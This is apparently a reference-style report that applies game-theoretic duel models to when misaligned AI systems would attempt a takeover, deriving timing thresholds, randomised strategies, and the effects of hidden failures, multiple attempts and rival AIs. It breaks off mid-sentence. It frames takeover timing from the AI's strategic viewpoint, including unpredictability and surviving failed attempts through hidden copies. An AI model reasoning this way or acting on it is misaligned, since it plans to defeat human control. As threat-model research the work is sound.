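# Duel models of when a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover

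## The duel as a model of the takeover decision

In game theory, a duel is a game in which each player has a limited number of shots, usually one, and decides only when to fire. The chance of hitting improves with time. Duel models of AI takeover apply this to AI systems that might try to seize control from humans. An AI that waits may grow more capable, and so more likely to succeed, but another AI may succeed first.

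### Blackwell's duel

The duel problem began as a conversation among mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked largely on military questions. According to BlackPast, David Blackwell, a statistician then teaching at Howard University, spent the summers of 1948 to 1950 there and studied duels with Meyer Girshick and others. *An Oral History with David Blackwell* (Blackwell, 2003) describes the set-up. Two people walk towards each other, each with a gun and one bullet. Either may fire at any moment, but a man who has fired cannot run away and keeps moving forward, as if on a treadmill. Waiting gives a man a better shot but also gives his opponent time to shoot first.

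The classroom sheet *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* quotes a 1985 interview in which Blackwell said that the group needed "about a day" to work out the theory. He then considered a duel with silent guns, in which a duellist who is still standing doesn't know whether his opponent has missed or has yet to fire. He should walk right up to an opponent whose gun is empty, but shoot soon at one whose gun is loaded. Blackwell explained that the solution with noisy guns is a definite moment to fire, while the solution with silent guns is a probability distribution over moments.

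Variations followed quickly. RAND's publication list, *M. A. Girshick*, includes his 1949 memorandum extending the silent duel to arbitrary accuracy. In *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, Bellman and Blackwell (1949) studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently. In *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, Alpern and Howard (2017) date the first extensive work to 1948–1952 and note that the government declassified some of the memoranda only later.

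Outsiders learned the theory mostly from later publications. Rodrigo Restrepo published a solution for duels with several shots in 1957, Samuel Karlin covered duels in a 1959 textbook, and the RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher published *Games of Strategy* in 1961, which RAND later reissued. Teraoka, in *決闘のゲーム理論* ("The game theory of duels"), names these three as the leading early contributors. Restrepo's paper became hard to find. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, could find no digital copy and bought a printed volume.

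Later writers have proposed civilian uses for the duel. Yanovskaya, in *Game involving the choice of the moment of time*, mentions competition for markets and advertising campaigns, and a textbook section, O'Reilly's *5.3 Duels (Optional)*, suggests a fight between two companies for control of a third. When an interviewer asked Blackwell in 2002 whether anyone had applied the results, he knew of no case. That is a reason to use the duel as a way to reason carefully about timing, and to be more cautious about treating it as a tested predictor of what rivals do.

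### From pistols to takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A takeover attempt, or simply an attempt, is a single try by such a system to take lasting control from humans, on a scale they could not reverse.

If such a system exists and would gain from a takeover, it still has to choose when to attempt one, and it has reasons to wait. An attempt today might fail because the system is too weak at planning or hacking, lacks access to anything important, or has operators who check its work closely. A year later it may have more computing power, wider access and more of its operators' trust. If it tried too early and was caught, its operators would presumably shut it down or retrain it.

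Rivals give a misaligned AI a reason to attempt a takeover early. Several companies build advanced AI and keep producing new models, so a misaligned system may coexist with others whose goals conflict with its own. If one of them takes over, the rest have probably lost their chance. Writers on AI have modelled this rivalry in several ways, and the duel is a particularly simple model.

A duel fits the takeover decision better than a simple race because a takeover attempt can fail, and an early attempt is more likely to fail. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) sets out the main families of games about when to act. In a war of attrition, the player who holds out longest wins. In a preemption game, each player prefers to stop first. A duel resembles a preemption game, except that firing first does not guarantee victory.

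| In the duel | In the takeover model |
|---|---|
| Player | A misaligned AI whose goals conflict with those of its rivals |
| Bullet | The AI's single attempt |
| Closing distance | Time, during which the AI's capability grows |
| Accuracy function | The success curve A(t): the probability that an attempt made at time t succeeds |
| Noise of the shot | Whether the rival AIs learn at once of a failed attempt (a noisy duel) or never learn of it (a silent duel) |
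| Hit | The attempt succeeds and humans lose control to that AI |
| Miss | The attempt fails, humans keep control, and that AI is out of the contest |
| End of the game | The first success, or the last failure if every attempt fails |

The correspondence is loose in a few places. Blackwell's duellists shoot at each other, whereas AIs attempting a takeover would aim at control held by humans. Duel theory already includes contests with a shared target. In *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (2019), both players shoot at a single target. Alpern and Howard describe a row of marksmen walking towards a row of targets, where whoever hits from the greatest distance takes the prize, and they solve the silent version for any number of marksmen. Kun describes a duel without guns, in which two players each try an action whose chance of success rises with time, and the first to succeed collects a dollar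 from the other. In every case, one player's success ends the other's chance of winning, and the mathematics is the same whether it does so by killing him or by taking the only prize. A contest with a shared target, won by the first player to succeed, is a common-target contest.

The table has no row for humans because they are the target and have no moves in the basic model. Everything they do to protect themselves enters the model through A(t), which is lower when security and monitoring are better. In a pistol duel, it only matters whether the opponent hears a shot, but rival AIs might notice a failed takeover attempt that humans miss, or the reverse. "Noisy" and "silent" here refer only to what the rivals learn.

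Yanovskaya's *Duel* gives a player 1 point for killing the opponent, −1 for dying and 0 in all other cases, so a double miss scores halfway between victory and defeat. That is reasonable for duellists, who both survive a double miss, but much less obviously so for two AIs that have both attempted a takeover and failed, since humans are still in charge and both systems probably face shutdown.

### What the mapping takes for granted

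Four assumptions carry the model.

In the duel model, each AI has one attempt. This assumption would not hold if an AI could fail, escape the consequences and try again, or if it could spread its effort over many small steps. Such changes can alter the form of the solution as well as its numerical values. For example, Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that in certain duels, players who can vary their rate of fire continuously do not need to randomise.

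The duel model assumes that an attempt either succeeds completely or fails completely. This assumption would not hold if partial success were possible, for example if an AI could copy itself beyond its developer's reach without gaining control of anything else, or use a partly successful attempt to bargain for concessions.

Players in the duel model know their own success curves and their rivals'. That would not hold if an AI misjudged its chances or could not tell how strong its rivals were. An essay from the think tank IEET counts this assumption among the major limitations of the classic duel, since real duellists would often have to guess. *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game* (2024) offers a way for players to estimate the unknown values over repeated plays, but a player with a single attempt cannot learn this way.

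The model assumes that an AI that succeeds in taking over shuts out the rest. This assumption would be false if the successful AI shared power with the others, if a rival could overthrow it later, or if two AIs had goals similar enough that each gained from the other's success.

### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

The best moment for an AI to act depends on when its rival will act, and vice versa. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. For example, two equally good players in a duel might each choose among three moments, at which an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The payoffs below were calculated for this report from Yanovskaya's formulas.

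In the noisy version, if a player attempts at 0.4 and fails, the rival hears it, waits until the last moment and cannot fail. Attempting at 0.4 against a rival who plans to wait longer is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Attempting at 0.6 against a rival who plans to wait until the end is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If both players choose 0.6, each expects 0, and a player who switches to either of the other moments expects −0.2. Neither has a reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that each player chooses one definite moment.

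In the silent version the rival does not hear a failure and goes ahead at the moment it had planned. For a player who attempts at x, before a rival who attempts at y, the expected payoff becomes

A(x) − (1 − A(x)) · A(y).

The first term is the chance of succeeding at once. The second is the chance of failing and then losing to the rival's attempt. Filling in the three moments gives this table, where each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

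| | Rival at 0.4 | Rival at 0.6 | Rival at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt at 0.4 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| Attempt at 0.6 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Attempt at 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The choices now form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An attempt at 0.4 has a slight edge over one at 0.6, an attempt at 0.6 does better than waiting for certainty, and waiting for certainty does better than an attempt at 0.4. A rival who knew when a player would act could always choose a moment that does better against it, so no pair of fixed moments is an equilibrium.

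The players can reach an equilibrium by using a mixed strategy, which picks the moment at random from a fixed distribution. Here that distribution puts probability 5/11 on the first moment, 5/11 on the second and 1/11 on the third. Against a rival who plays this way, an attempt at 0.4 has an expected value of (5/11)(0.04) − (1/11)(0.20) = 0, and attempts at the other two moments also have an expected value of 0. Checking these three moments is enough because, as Laraki and colleagues note, a player who cannot gain by switching to any pure strategy, meaning a single definite moment, cannot gain by switching to a mixed one. So if both players use this distribution, neither can gain by changing strategy, and they are in equilibrium.

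An AI could make the timing of a takeover unpredictable without choosing it at random. Blackwell recalled a result that he and Richard Bellman had found for card games: a player can let the cards he holds decide whether he bluffs, and an opponent who cannot see the cards faces exactly the same uncertainty as if the player had tossed a coin. Similarly, an AI whose timing depended on private facts, such as which security flaw it had found that week, could look equally random to its rivals while having a definite reason for every choice.

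### When the success curve stops rising

The last attempt in the three-moment duel cannot fail, and this assumption is not specific to the example. Kun and O'Reilly's textbook section both set the chance of success at 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and in Alpern and Howard a marksman at zero range never misses. The assumption makes sense for pistols, and the argument relies heavily on it, because it means that a player who outlasts a rival's failed attempt is certain to win.

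The AI's chance of success, A(t), may never reach 1. It depends on the AI's capability and on the defences the AI has to get past, which humans can improve while it waits. If defences keep pace with the AI, A(t) may level off at 0.5 or 0.1. If they improve faster than the AI does, A(t) may peak and then fall, so an AI that keeps waiting would miss its best chance even if it had no rivals. A failed attempt by one AI could also prompt humans to tighten security against all the others.

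The RAND group had at least seen the abstract problem of a duel in which the chance of hitting can fall as well as rise. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Non-Zero-Sum Dynkin Games in Continuous Time* (2010) cites a 1949 memorandum by Blackwell on the noisy duel with "arbitrary nonmonotone accuracy". Yanovskaya's formula for the noisy duel also allows for this, because after a miss it uses the survivor's highest remaining accuracy instead of assuming that accuracy will reach 1. But the best-known timing rules assume that accuracy rises to certainty, and it is an open question how much of them still applies when humans can hold accuracy down or push it back.

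## When a failed attempt is seen: the noisy duel

When the players in the three-moment duel could hear each other's failures, both attempted at 0.6, the first moment at which their success probabilities added up to at least one. The same rule holds when players can act at any time and their chances of success rise to certainty. Both then act when the two probabilities sum to exactly one.

### Deriving the rule

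Yanovskaya gives the payoff for the noisy duel on the same scale as before, from 1 for a win to −1 for a loss. Call the players AI 1 and AI 2, with success curves A₁(t) and A₂(t). AI 1 plans its attempt for moment x and AI 2 for moment y. The expected payoff to AI 1 is

- A₁(x) − (1 − A₁(x)) · M₂ if AI 1 acts first,
- −A₂(y) + (1 − A₂(y)) · M₁ if AI 2 acts first,
- A₁(t) − A₂(t) if both act at the same moment t.

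M₂ is AI 2's ceiling, the highest success probability it can still reach by waiting, and M₁ is AI 1's ceiling. These ceilings replace A(y) in the silent duel's formula because an AI that knows its rival has failed can wait for its best chance.

If both curves rise to 1, both ceilings are 1. The first payoff becomes 2A₁(x) − 1 and the second becomes 1 − 2A₂(y). One of the two AIs is then sure to win, so we only need to compare AI 1's chances of winning. If AI 1 goes first at time t, it wins with probability A₁(t). If it lets AI 2 go first at time t, it wins whenever AI 2 fails, which happens with probability 1 − A₂(t).

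Ha (2019), in *Three Way Duels*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, follows two duellists through this comparison. Early on, their chances of hitting are 1/5 and 1/6. The better shot would win with probability 1/5 by firing, but with probability 5/6 if the other fired, so she waits. Later the chances are 1/2 and 3/10, and she would still rather see the other fire, since she would then win with probability 7/10. When the chances reach 3/5 and 2/5, she wins with probability 3/5 either way. If she waits any longer, her opponent can fire just before she does, with a chance above 2/5, and leave her with less than 3/5. The opponent's comparison balances at the same moment, so neither gains by moving away from it. The condition is

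A₁(t) + A₂(t) = 1.

If both AIs have the same success curve, A(t) = t, both act at t = 1/2, each wins half the time, and the value of the game is 0. The threshold is a success probability, so the date depends on the curves. If both AIs improve more slowly at first, with A(t) = t², they act later, at t ≈ 0.707, but still with a success probability of 1/2 each.

A similar rule applies when players take turns. In *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game*, a player should shoot once its chance of hitting now plus its rival's chance on the next turn reaches one. In one example, the weaker player's chance at distance d is 1/d and the stronger player's is 1/√d. On the weaker player's turn at distance 4, its chance is 0.25 and its rival's next chance is 0.58. These add up to 0.83, so the weaker player steps forward. At distance 3, the stronger player's chance is 0.58 and the weaker player's next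 chance is 0.50. These add up to 1.08, so the stronger player shoots.

It might seem that an AI that badly wanted to rule, or one that dreaded a rival's rule, would act at a different point. Positselskaya (2007), in *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions*, lets each player have its own gain from winning and its own loss from a rival's win. Write G for the gain and L for the loss. For AI 1, the payoff from going first minus the payoff from letting AI 2 go first comes to

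(G + L) · (A₁(t) + A₂(t) − 1).

This is zero at the same moment whatever G and L are, as long as their sum is positive, so stronger motives raise the stakes without changing the timing. The result depends on one of the two AIs always winning in the end, because a future in which neither took over could have its own value.

Positselskaya's equilibrium is approximate, meaning that no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching strategies. Each player picks its moment at random from a very short interval just after the threshold, which avoids the case where both act at exactly the same instant.

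### When one AI is stronger

Suppose AI 1 has the curve t and AI 2 has the curve t², so AI 2 is weaker until the end. The rule gives t + t² = 1, so t ≈ 0.618. At that moment, AI 1 would succeed with probability 0.618 and AI 2 with probability 0.382. The value of the game to AI 1 is 2 × 0.618 − 1 ≈ 0.236, or exactly √5 − 2.

Both AIs act later than two AIs with the curve t would, even though AI 1 is no weaker than before. At t = 1/2, AI 2 has only a 0.25 chance of success. AI 1 would win with probability 0.5 if it acted first and 0.75 if AI 2 acted first, so it waits. AI 2 also waits, because it would win with probability 0.25 if it acted first and 0.5 if AI 1 did. Since AI 2 is less of a threat early on, AI 1 can wait for its own odds to improve.

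A wider gap has a larger effect. If AI 2's curve is t⁵, the two probabilities sum to one at t ≈ 0.755, where AI 1 has about a 75% chance and AI 2 about 25%. So the model predicts that a clear leader would wait until it was fairly confident, while two closely matched AIs would each attempt a takeover at about even odds. Humans lose in both cases, because if the first attempt fails, the other AI waits until it is certain to succeed. Nothing in this version of the model stops its success curve from reaching 1.

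### Aiming at the same target

In a common-target contest, the first player to succeed wins, and a player that fails drops out without harming its rivals. In *The existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium point in an m-player game*, Presman and Sonin (2006) define a silent contest that can have a common target, a separate target for each player, or two players who target each other.

With two players, the noisy rule still holds after the change of target. *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) surveys contests in which an umpire pays one unit to whoever hits first and the loser pays nothing. In the noisy version, a player's threshold is the point where its chance of winning now equals the chance that its rival misses multiplied by its own best chance later. When the best later chance is 1, this reduces to the sum-to-one rule.

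A truel is a shoot-out among three players, so a player who hits one opponent still has to deal with the other. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* recounts D. Kilgour's 1975 finding that the weakest player often has the best odds of survival, because the two stronger players do best to shoot at each other while the weakest stands aside.

A takeover attempt is closer to the common-target contest, because a successful AI shuts out all its rivals at once and doesn't have to choose which to attack. The truel would become relevant if AIs acted against one another beforehand, for example by exposing a rival's plans to its developer. An AI that did this would remove one competitor without winning anything itself, and the strongest AI would be the natural one to expose.

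The contest also needs a rule for ties. In one noisy contest that Saito and Dohi describe, two players who hit at the same moment both collect the full prize. That game has infinitely many equilibria, and in some of them both players wait well past the sum-to-one point. They can even wait until neither would miss. Two AIs with incompatible goals cannot both take control, so Ha's tie rule fits takeover better. Under that rule, a coin toss decides which player acts slightly earlier, and the others can still hold back.

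### Three or more rivals

Ha applies this rule to three players with the same curve, A(t) = t. If a player goes first at time t, it wins with probability t. If someone else goes first and fails, which happens with probability 1 − t, two equal players remain, and each wins half the time. The two options are equally good when

t = (1 − t) · 1/2,

which gives t = 1/3. If the first attempt fails, the remaining two plan to act at 1/2, and if the next attempt fails too, the last player waits until t = 1.

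This is an equilibrium because no player can do better by deviating while the other two follow the plan. If the player acts before 1/3, it wins with probability below 1/3. If it waits until after 1/3, one of the others acts first at 1/3 and fails with probability 2/3. The player that waited then wins the remaining duel with probability 1/2, so its overall chance of winning is 1/3, no better than under the plan.

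Ha solves the equal case only for three, but the same step works for any number. If there are n equal AIs and the first attempt fails, n − 1 remain, each with a 1/(n − 1) chance of winning. Setting t equal to (1 − t)/(n − 1) gives a threshold of 1/n. If attempts keep failing, the threshold rises to 1/(n − 1), then 1/(n − 2), and so on up to 1. The successful attempt is equally likely to be the first, the second, or any other up to the nth, so on average (n − 1)/2 attempts fail before one succeeds.

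| Equal AIs | Success probability at the first attempt | Chance that the first attempt fails | Average number of failures before a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.5 |

More competitors therefore mean earlier and weaker attempts. With ten equal AIs, humans would probably see several failed takeovers before a successful one. Those failures would be a valuable warning if humans could act on them, but in this version of the model humans do not respond.

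Unequal players are harder to analyse. Ha considers one strong player with the curve t and two weak ones with the curve t², and proposes that all three plan to act at t ≈ 0.477. Ha calls this an equilibrium but notes that either weak player would gain by waiting if it alone changed its plan. Ha argues that the other weak player would copy the change and the strong player would respond, until all three returned to their original plans. But this is not an equilibrium by the usual definition, which requires that no player can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

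A different solution comes from finding when a weak player would rather go first than let the strong player do so. A weak player who goes first at time t wins with probability t². If the strong player goes first instead, it fails with probability 1 − t and leaves the two weak players with equal chances, so each wins with probability (1 − t)/2. These probabilities are equal at t = 1/2. The strong player can safely wait until then, because neither weak player wants to go first any earlier. After that, a weak player would try to go first, so the strong player acts at 1/2, just ahead of them. It wins with probability 0.5, and each weak player wins with probability 0.25. This is an approximate equilibrium in Positselskaya's sense, since the strong player could gain slightly by acting even closer to the moment when the weak players would act.

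When the three players have different curves, t, t² and t³, Ha finds no moment that suits both of the stronger players and conjectures that the equilibrium must involve randomising. The same reasoning suggests that an approximate equilibrium doesn't need randomising. The strongest player acts just before t ≈ 0.522, when the middle player would start to pre-empt, and the weakest waits for the others to fail.

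In both examples the strongest AI makes the first attempt. It waits for a higher success probability against weak rivals than against equals, acting at about 0.5 with two weak rivals and at 0.33 with two equals.

### More than one attempt

An AI might survive a failed attempt, for example because a copy is running in another data centre, or because its operators catch one plan without realising how many others there are. Duel theory models this by giving a player several bullets. Teraoka reports that Fox and Kimeldorf solved the noisy duel for any success curves and any number of bullets on each side. Positselskaya states their result as a formula that gives the time of the next shot for every combination of bullets remaining. With one bullet each, the formula reduces to the sum-to-one rule.

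An online notebook titled *Duel* derives the answer for equal curves by building up from small cases. Suppose AI 1 has two attempts and AI 2 has one. If AI 1 goes first, it succeeds with probability x. If it fails, each AI has one attempt left and even odds of winning, so AI 1's overall probability of winning is x + (1 − x)/2. If AI 2 goes first, AI 1 wins with probability 1 − x. The two probabilities are equal at a threshold of x = 1/3, where AI 1 wins two thirds of the time. With three attempts against one, the threshold is 1/4 and AI 1 wins three quarters of the time.

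In general, if AI 1 has m attempts and AI 2 has n, the first attempt comes at a success probability of 1/(m + n), and AI 1 wins with probability m/(m + n). To see why, suppose the pattern already holds for every contest with one attempt fewer. Going first and letting the rival go first are then equally good when

x + (1 − x) · (m − 1)/(m + n − 1) = (1 − x) · m/(m + n − 1),

and the solution is x = 1/(m + n).

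This looks much like the result for n equal AIs with one attempt each, and a single rule covers both. If the AIs have equal curves and N attempts left between them, the next attempt comes when its success probability reaches 1/N, however the attempts are divided. Each AI's chance of winning is its share of the N attempts. If three AIs had one, one and three attempts, the first attempt would come at a success probability of 0.2, and the AI with three attempts would win 60% of the time. An AI with more than one attempt would therefore make its rivals act earlier too, including those with only one.

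An AI might also work towards a takeover through many small moves. *Noisy Fighter-Bomber Duel* (Positselskaya, 2009) solves a duel in which one player spends its resource continuously and the other uses it in whole units. Spreading effort out helps because the player can stop, watch the rival and adjust. Splitting a unit into pieces gives no advantage if the player spends them all at the same moment. By Positselskaya's formula, if both players have the same success curve and one unit each, the first action comes when the probability of success is about 0.39. The player that can spread its effort then wins about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if it used its unit in a single attempt.

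These results assume that every player knows how many attempts the others have left, which is more plausible for bullets in a duel than for hidden copies of an AI.

### What the waiting AI must know and keep

A player gains from a rival's failure only if it learns of the failure in time and can still use its own attempt afterwards.

The noisy duel requires rivals to learn of a failed attempt quickly. Under Ha's tie rule, a player about to act can hear a miss and hold back at the last instant. But a takeover attempt could take weeks, and much of it might be hidden until late. A rival might already have started its own attempt by the time it learned that the first had failed.

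An AI might not know that it has a rival. Sweat (1971), in *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, studied a duel in which Red can see Blue from the start, but Blue notices Red only at some random distance, and Red never learns when that happens. An AI in Blue's position has no competitive reason to hurry until it discovers its rival, and an AI in Red's position cannot tell whether its rival has discovered it. Teraoka studied duels in which a gun may be empty. In the takeover model, an empty gun could represent a suspected rival that has no intention of seizing control.

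The players also need to know each other's success curves, and learning them takes a lot of practice. In one set of ten simulated runs in *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game*, it took 656 duels before every run had found the best strategy. When the players settled on a strategy faster, three of the ten runs ended up with the wrong one.

Even with perfect information, an AI benefits from waiting for a rival to fail only if it keeps its own chance of success. If a failed attempt led humans to restrict every AI, the waiting AI's highest possible chance of success would drop, and so would the reward for letting another AI go first.

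If news of a failed attempt never arrives, the sum-to-one rule fails even for two equal AIs. No fixed moment is safe, as in the silent version of the three-moment duel. If AI 2 plans to act at 1/2, AI 1 can act just before then for an expected payoff of about 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0 in the noisy duel.

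## When a failed attempt stays hidden: the silent duel

Acting just before the rival gives a positive expected payoff against any fixed time, not only 1/2. Suppose both AIs have the success curve A(t) = t and AI 2 plans to act at time y. If AI 1 acts just before y, its expected payoff is about y − (1 − y) · y = y², which is above zero for every y > 0. If y is small, AI 1 does better by waiting until t = 1. It then loses with probability y and wins otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 − 2y. AI 2's best fixed time is y = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, where these two payoffs are equal, but AI 1 can still expect about 0.17. Two equal AIs should each be able to hold the other's expected payoff to 0, so AI 2 needs to act at a time that AI 1 cannot predict.

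### Deriving the random timing

Ha looks for a density f(t), a curve whose area between two moments is the probability that the AI acts between them. Suppose AI 1 uses such a density, starting at some time a, and AI 2 makes its attempt at y. Two quantities describe AI 1's prospects:

- E(y) is the probability that AI 1 acts before y and succeeds.
- L(y) is the probability that AI 1's chosen moment comes after y and that an attempt at that moment would succeed.

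AI 1 wins if it succeeds before y, or if AI 2 fails and AI 1 succeeds later. It loses if it has not succeeded by y and AI 2 then succeeds. Its expected payoff is therefore

E(y) + (1 − y) · L(y) − y · (1 − E(y)).

The game between equals has value 0, so this expression must be 0 for every y from a to 1. Otherwise AI 2 could beat AI 1's strategy by picking the right moment.

As y moves forward, E(y) rises and L(y) falls at the same rate, h(y) = y · f(y). Differentiating the expression twice gives

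4h(y) + 2y · h′(y) = 0.

The solutions have the form h(y) = k/y², so f(y) = k/y³. Putting this back into the payoff leaves

k · (1/a − 3) + y · (k · (1/a + 1) − 1) = 0.

This can hold for every y only if both brackets are zero. The first gives a = 1/3, and the second then gives k = 1/4. In equilibrium, each AI never acts before t = 1/3, and from then until t = 1 it picks its moment at random with density

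f(t) = 1/(4t³).

The area under this curve from 1/3 to 1 is (9 − 1)/8 = 1, as it must be for a probability distribution. The rival is indifferent too, because if AI 2 acts at any y from 1/3 to 1, AI 1's chances of winning and losing are equal, at (1 + y)/4 each. At y = 0.6, for example, E = 1/3 and L = 1/6, so AI 1 wins with probability 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.4 and loses with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. AI 2 does worse if it acts earlier than 1/3. An attempt at 0.2 succeeds with probability 0.2, and if it fails, AI 1 wins half the time, so AI 1 wins with probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 overall.

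The density falls steeply, so most attempts come early in the permitted range. An AI that draws its date from this density acts before t ≈ 0.447 half the time, and before t = 1/2, the threshold when failures are visible, 5/8 of the time. Only one attempt in ten comes after t ≈ 0.745. If the two AIs share a different success curve, the same distribution applies to the success probability instead of the date. With the curve t², for example, the earliest attempt comes at t ≈ 0.577, when it would succeed with probability 1/3.

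Hidden failures also give humans a chance of avoiding a takeover. When failures are visible and both curves rise to 1, one of the AIs always takes over, because an AI that sees its rival fail can wait until its own success is certain. In the silent duel, it doesn't know that its rival has failed, so it goes ahead at its chosen moment and may fail too. Averaged over the density, an attempt succeeds half the time, so both attempts fail with probability 1/4, and each AI takes over with probability 3/8.

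### When the contest starts late

Two AIs might become rivals only when both are already capable, for example if a company deploys them at the same time after long development. Ha solves this case for the curve t. If the contest opens at time b, and b is at most 1/3, the solution doesn't change. If b is between 1/3 and 1/2, each AI acts immediately with probability (3b − 1)/(2b²). Otherwise it waits until b/(2 − 3b) and then acts with density 1/(4t³). If b is above 1/2, both act immediately.

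If the contest opens when both AIs would succeed with probability 0.4, each acts at once with probability 0.625. Otherwise it waits until its chance of success is at least 0.5. Acting immediately has an advantage over acting at any fixed later moment, because a rival who expects it cannot act first. So if two AIs meet when each already has a better than even chance, both are certain to act at once, even though neither can see the other's failures.

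### Two unequal AIs

With different success curves, each AI's density has to leave the other indifferent, so it depends on how fast the other improves. Ha derives the general form for AI 1,

f₁(t) = k₁ · A₂′(t) / (A₁(t) · A₂(t)²),

where A₂′(t) is the rate at which AI 2's success probability is rising. AI 2's density has the same form with the two curves swapped.

In the earlier example, the curves were t for AI 1 and t² for AI 2. If each AI's density had to cover all of its probability, AI 1's would start at 0.481 and AI 2's at 0.455. But if only AI 2 were active between 0.455 and 0.481, it would gain by postponing those attempts until just before 0.481, when it would be stronger and still ahead of AI 1. Both densities must therefore start at the same time, 0.481. This leaves AI 2 with a probability of 0.073 of waiting until t = 1, when its attempt cannot fail but helps only if AI 1 has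 already failed.

Ha puts the value to AI 1 at 0.249 (0.248 with less intermediate rounding), slightly more than the 0.236 it gets when failures are visible, so secrecy helps the stronger AI a little here. Secrecy also moves the first attempts from 0.618 to as early as 0.481, when AI 1 would succeed with probability 0.48 and AI 2 with probability 0.23. Ha's densities imply that AI 1 takes over about 52% of the time, AI 2 takes over about 27% of the time, and both fail in the remaining 21%.

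### Many equal AIs and a consolation prize

So far, each AI has received 1/2 when both fail, on a scale where its own takeover is worth 1 to it and a rival's takeover is worth 0. Alpern and Howard replace this 1/2 with a consolation prize c, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and allow any number n of equal players. They have research tournaments in mind, in which each entrant tries one problem without knowing what the others are trying, and whoever solves the hardest one wins.

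Their theorem gives the only equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Three steps give its main quantities. Here p is the probability that a given AI's attempt fails, averaged over its random timing, and v is each AI's expected payoff.

1. An AI that waits until it cannot fail wins exactly when all the others have failed. Every moment in use must be equally good, so v = p^(n−1).
2. The AIs together receive 1 if any of them succeeds and nc if all fail. Their combined expected payoff is nv, so n · p^(n−1) = 1 − pⁿ + nc · pⁿ. This equation has exactly one solution for p between 0 and 1.
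3. An AI that acts at the earliest moment in use has nobody ahead of it. If its success probability then is s, its payoff is s + (1 − s) · cv, which must equal v. The earliest attempt therefore comes at s = v(1 − c)/(1 − cv).

If the AIs share the prize when all fail, so that the consolation prize c is 1/n, the earliest attempt comes at a success probability of 1/(n + 1). For two AIs, this is the 1/3 found above. If two AIs get nothing when both fail, they wait until their success probability reaches at least 0.414. If c is 0.9, they can attempt a takeover from about 0.18.

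| Equal AIs | Earliest attempt, shared prize | Earliest attempt, no prize | Chance that all fail, shared prize | Chance that all fail, no prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

When failures are visible, the first of n equal AIs acts once its chance of success reaches 1/n. Hiding failures can make the first attempt come much earlier when there are two AIs, but it hardly changes how early that attempt can come when there are ten, because the threshold with visible failures is already 0.10. Humans keep control only if every AI fails, so the chance of that shrinks as more AIs join.

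A larger prize for peace produces earlier attempts because, in Alpern and Howard's model, everyone receives the prize if all fail, including the AIs that tried to take over. When the prize is large, an AI loses little by making a weak early attempt and failing. The prize also gives no AI a reason to abstain, since one that never tried would receive no more than one that tried and failed. With two AIs, each still makes an attempt unless the other succeeds first. Raising the prize from 0 to 0.9 increases the chance that both fail from 17% to 48%, but only because their attempts come earlier and are weaker.

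For takeover, c would have to represent how an AI fares after its own attempt fails and humans stay in charge. If humans would shut it down or retrain it, c is probably close to 0, and the no-prize figures are more relevant. c does not include a payoff reserved for AIs that never try, because an attempt would forfeit it.

### Three or more unequal AIs

Presman and Sonin prove that a silent contest among any number of unequal players has exactly one equilibrium, given certain conditions on the players' accuracy functions, and they show how to construct it. They first published on the problem in Russian in 1977, and Alpern and Howard suspect that later writers who solved the equal case did not know of that work. Presman and Sonin's result is more general than the later one, except that it leaves out the consolation prize.

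Three worked cases show what such equilibria look like. Kurisu (1980), in *On a Three-Person Silent Marksmanship Contest*, gives 1 to the first player who hits and 0 to everyone else, with nothing for anyone if all miss. In takeover terms, three AIs with the curve t start at 0.283, in agreement with Alpern and Howard's formula. If the curves are t, t^1.5 and t², the three AIs behave differently:

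- The strongest acts at some point between t ≈ 0.446 and t ≈ 0.915, and takes over with probability 0.446.
- The middle one acts between t ≈ 0.446 and t = 1, and takes over with probability 0.298.
- The weakest starts at the same moment as the others, but with probability 0.44 it waits until t = 1. It takes over with probability 0.199.

These probabilities add up to 0.942, so humans keep control about 6% of the time, compared with 15% when all three have the curve t.

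The pattern is stronger in Kurisu's most unequal example, where the success curves are √t, t and t². The weakest AI makes no attempt before t ≈ 0.927, and with probability 0.92 it waits until the end. The other two often fail, but the weakest almost never does, so all three fail only about once in a thousand contests. An AI far behind its rivals would therefore be the easiest to predict and the hardest for humans to outlast. This depends heavily on its success curve eventually reaching 1. If human defences kept its chances low throughout, it would gain much less by waiting.

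### When only one side's failures are hidden

In what duel theorists call a silent-noisy duel, only one of the two AIs would learn of a failed attempt by the other. This might happen if one company published every security incident and the other kept its incidents to itself. Only the second company's AI would then hear of its rival's failure.

Teraoka (1981), in *Silent-Noisy Duel with Uncertain Existence of the Shot*, solves it for general accuracy functions, with the ordinary case of one certain shot each as a special case. If both curves are t, the hidden side randomises over the interval from a to 1 with a density proportional to 1/(t² + 2t − 1)^(3/2). For this density to sum to one, a has to satisfy

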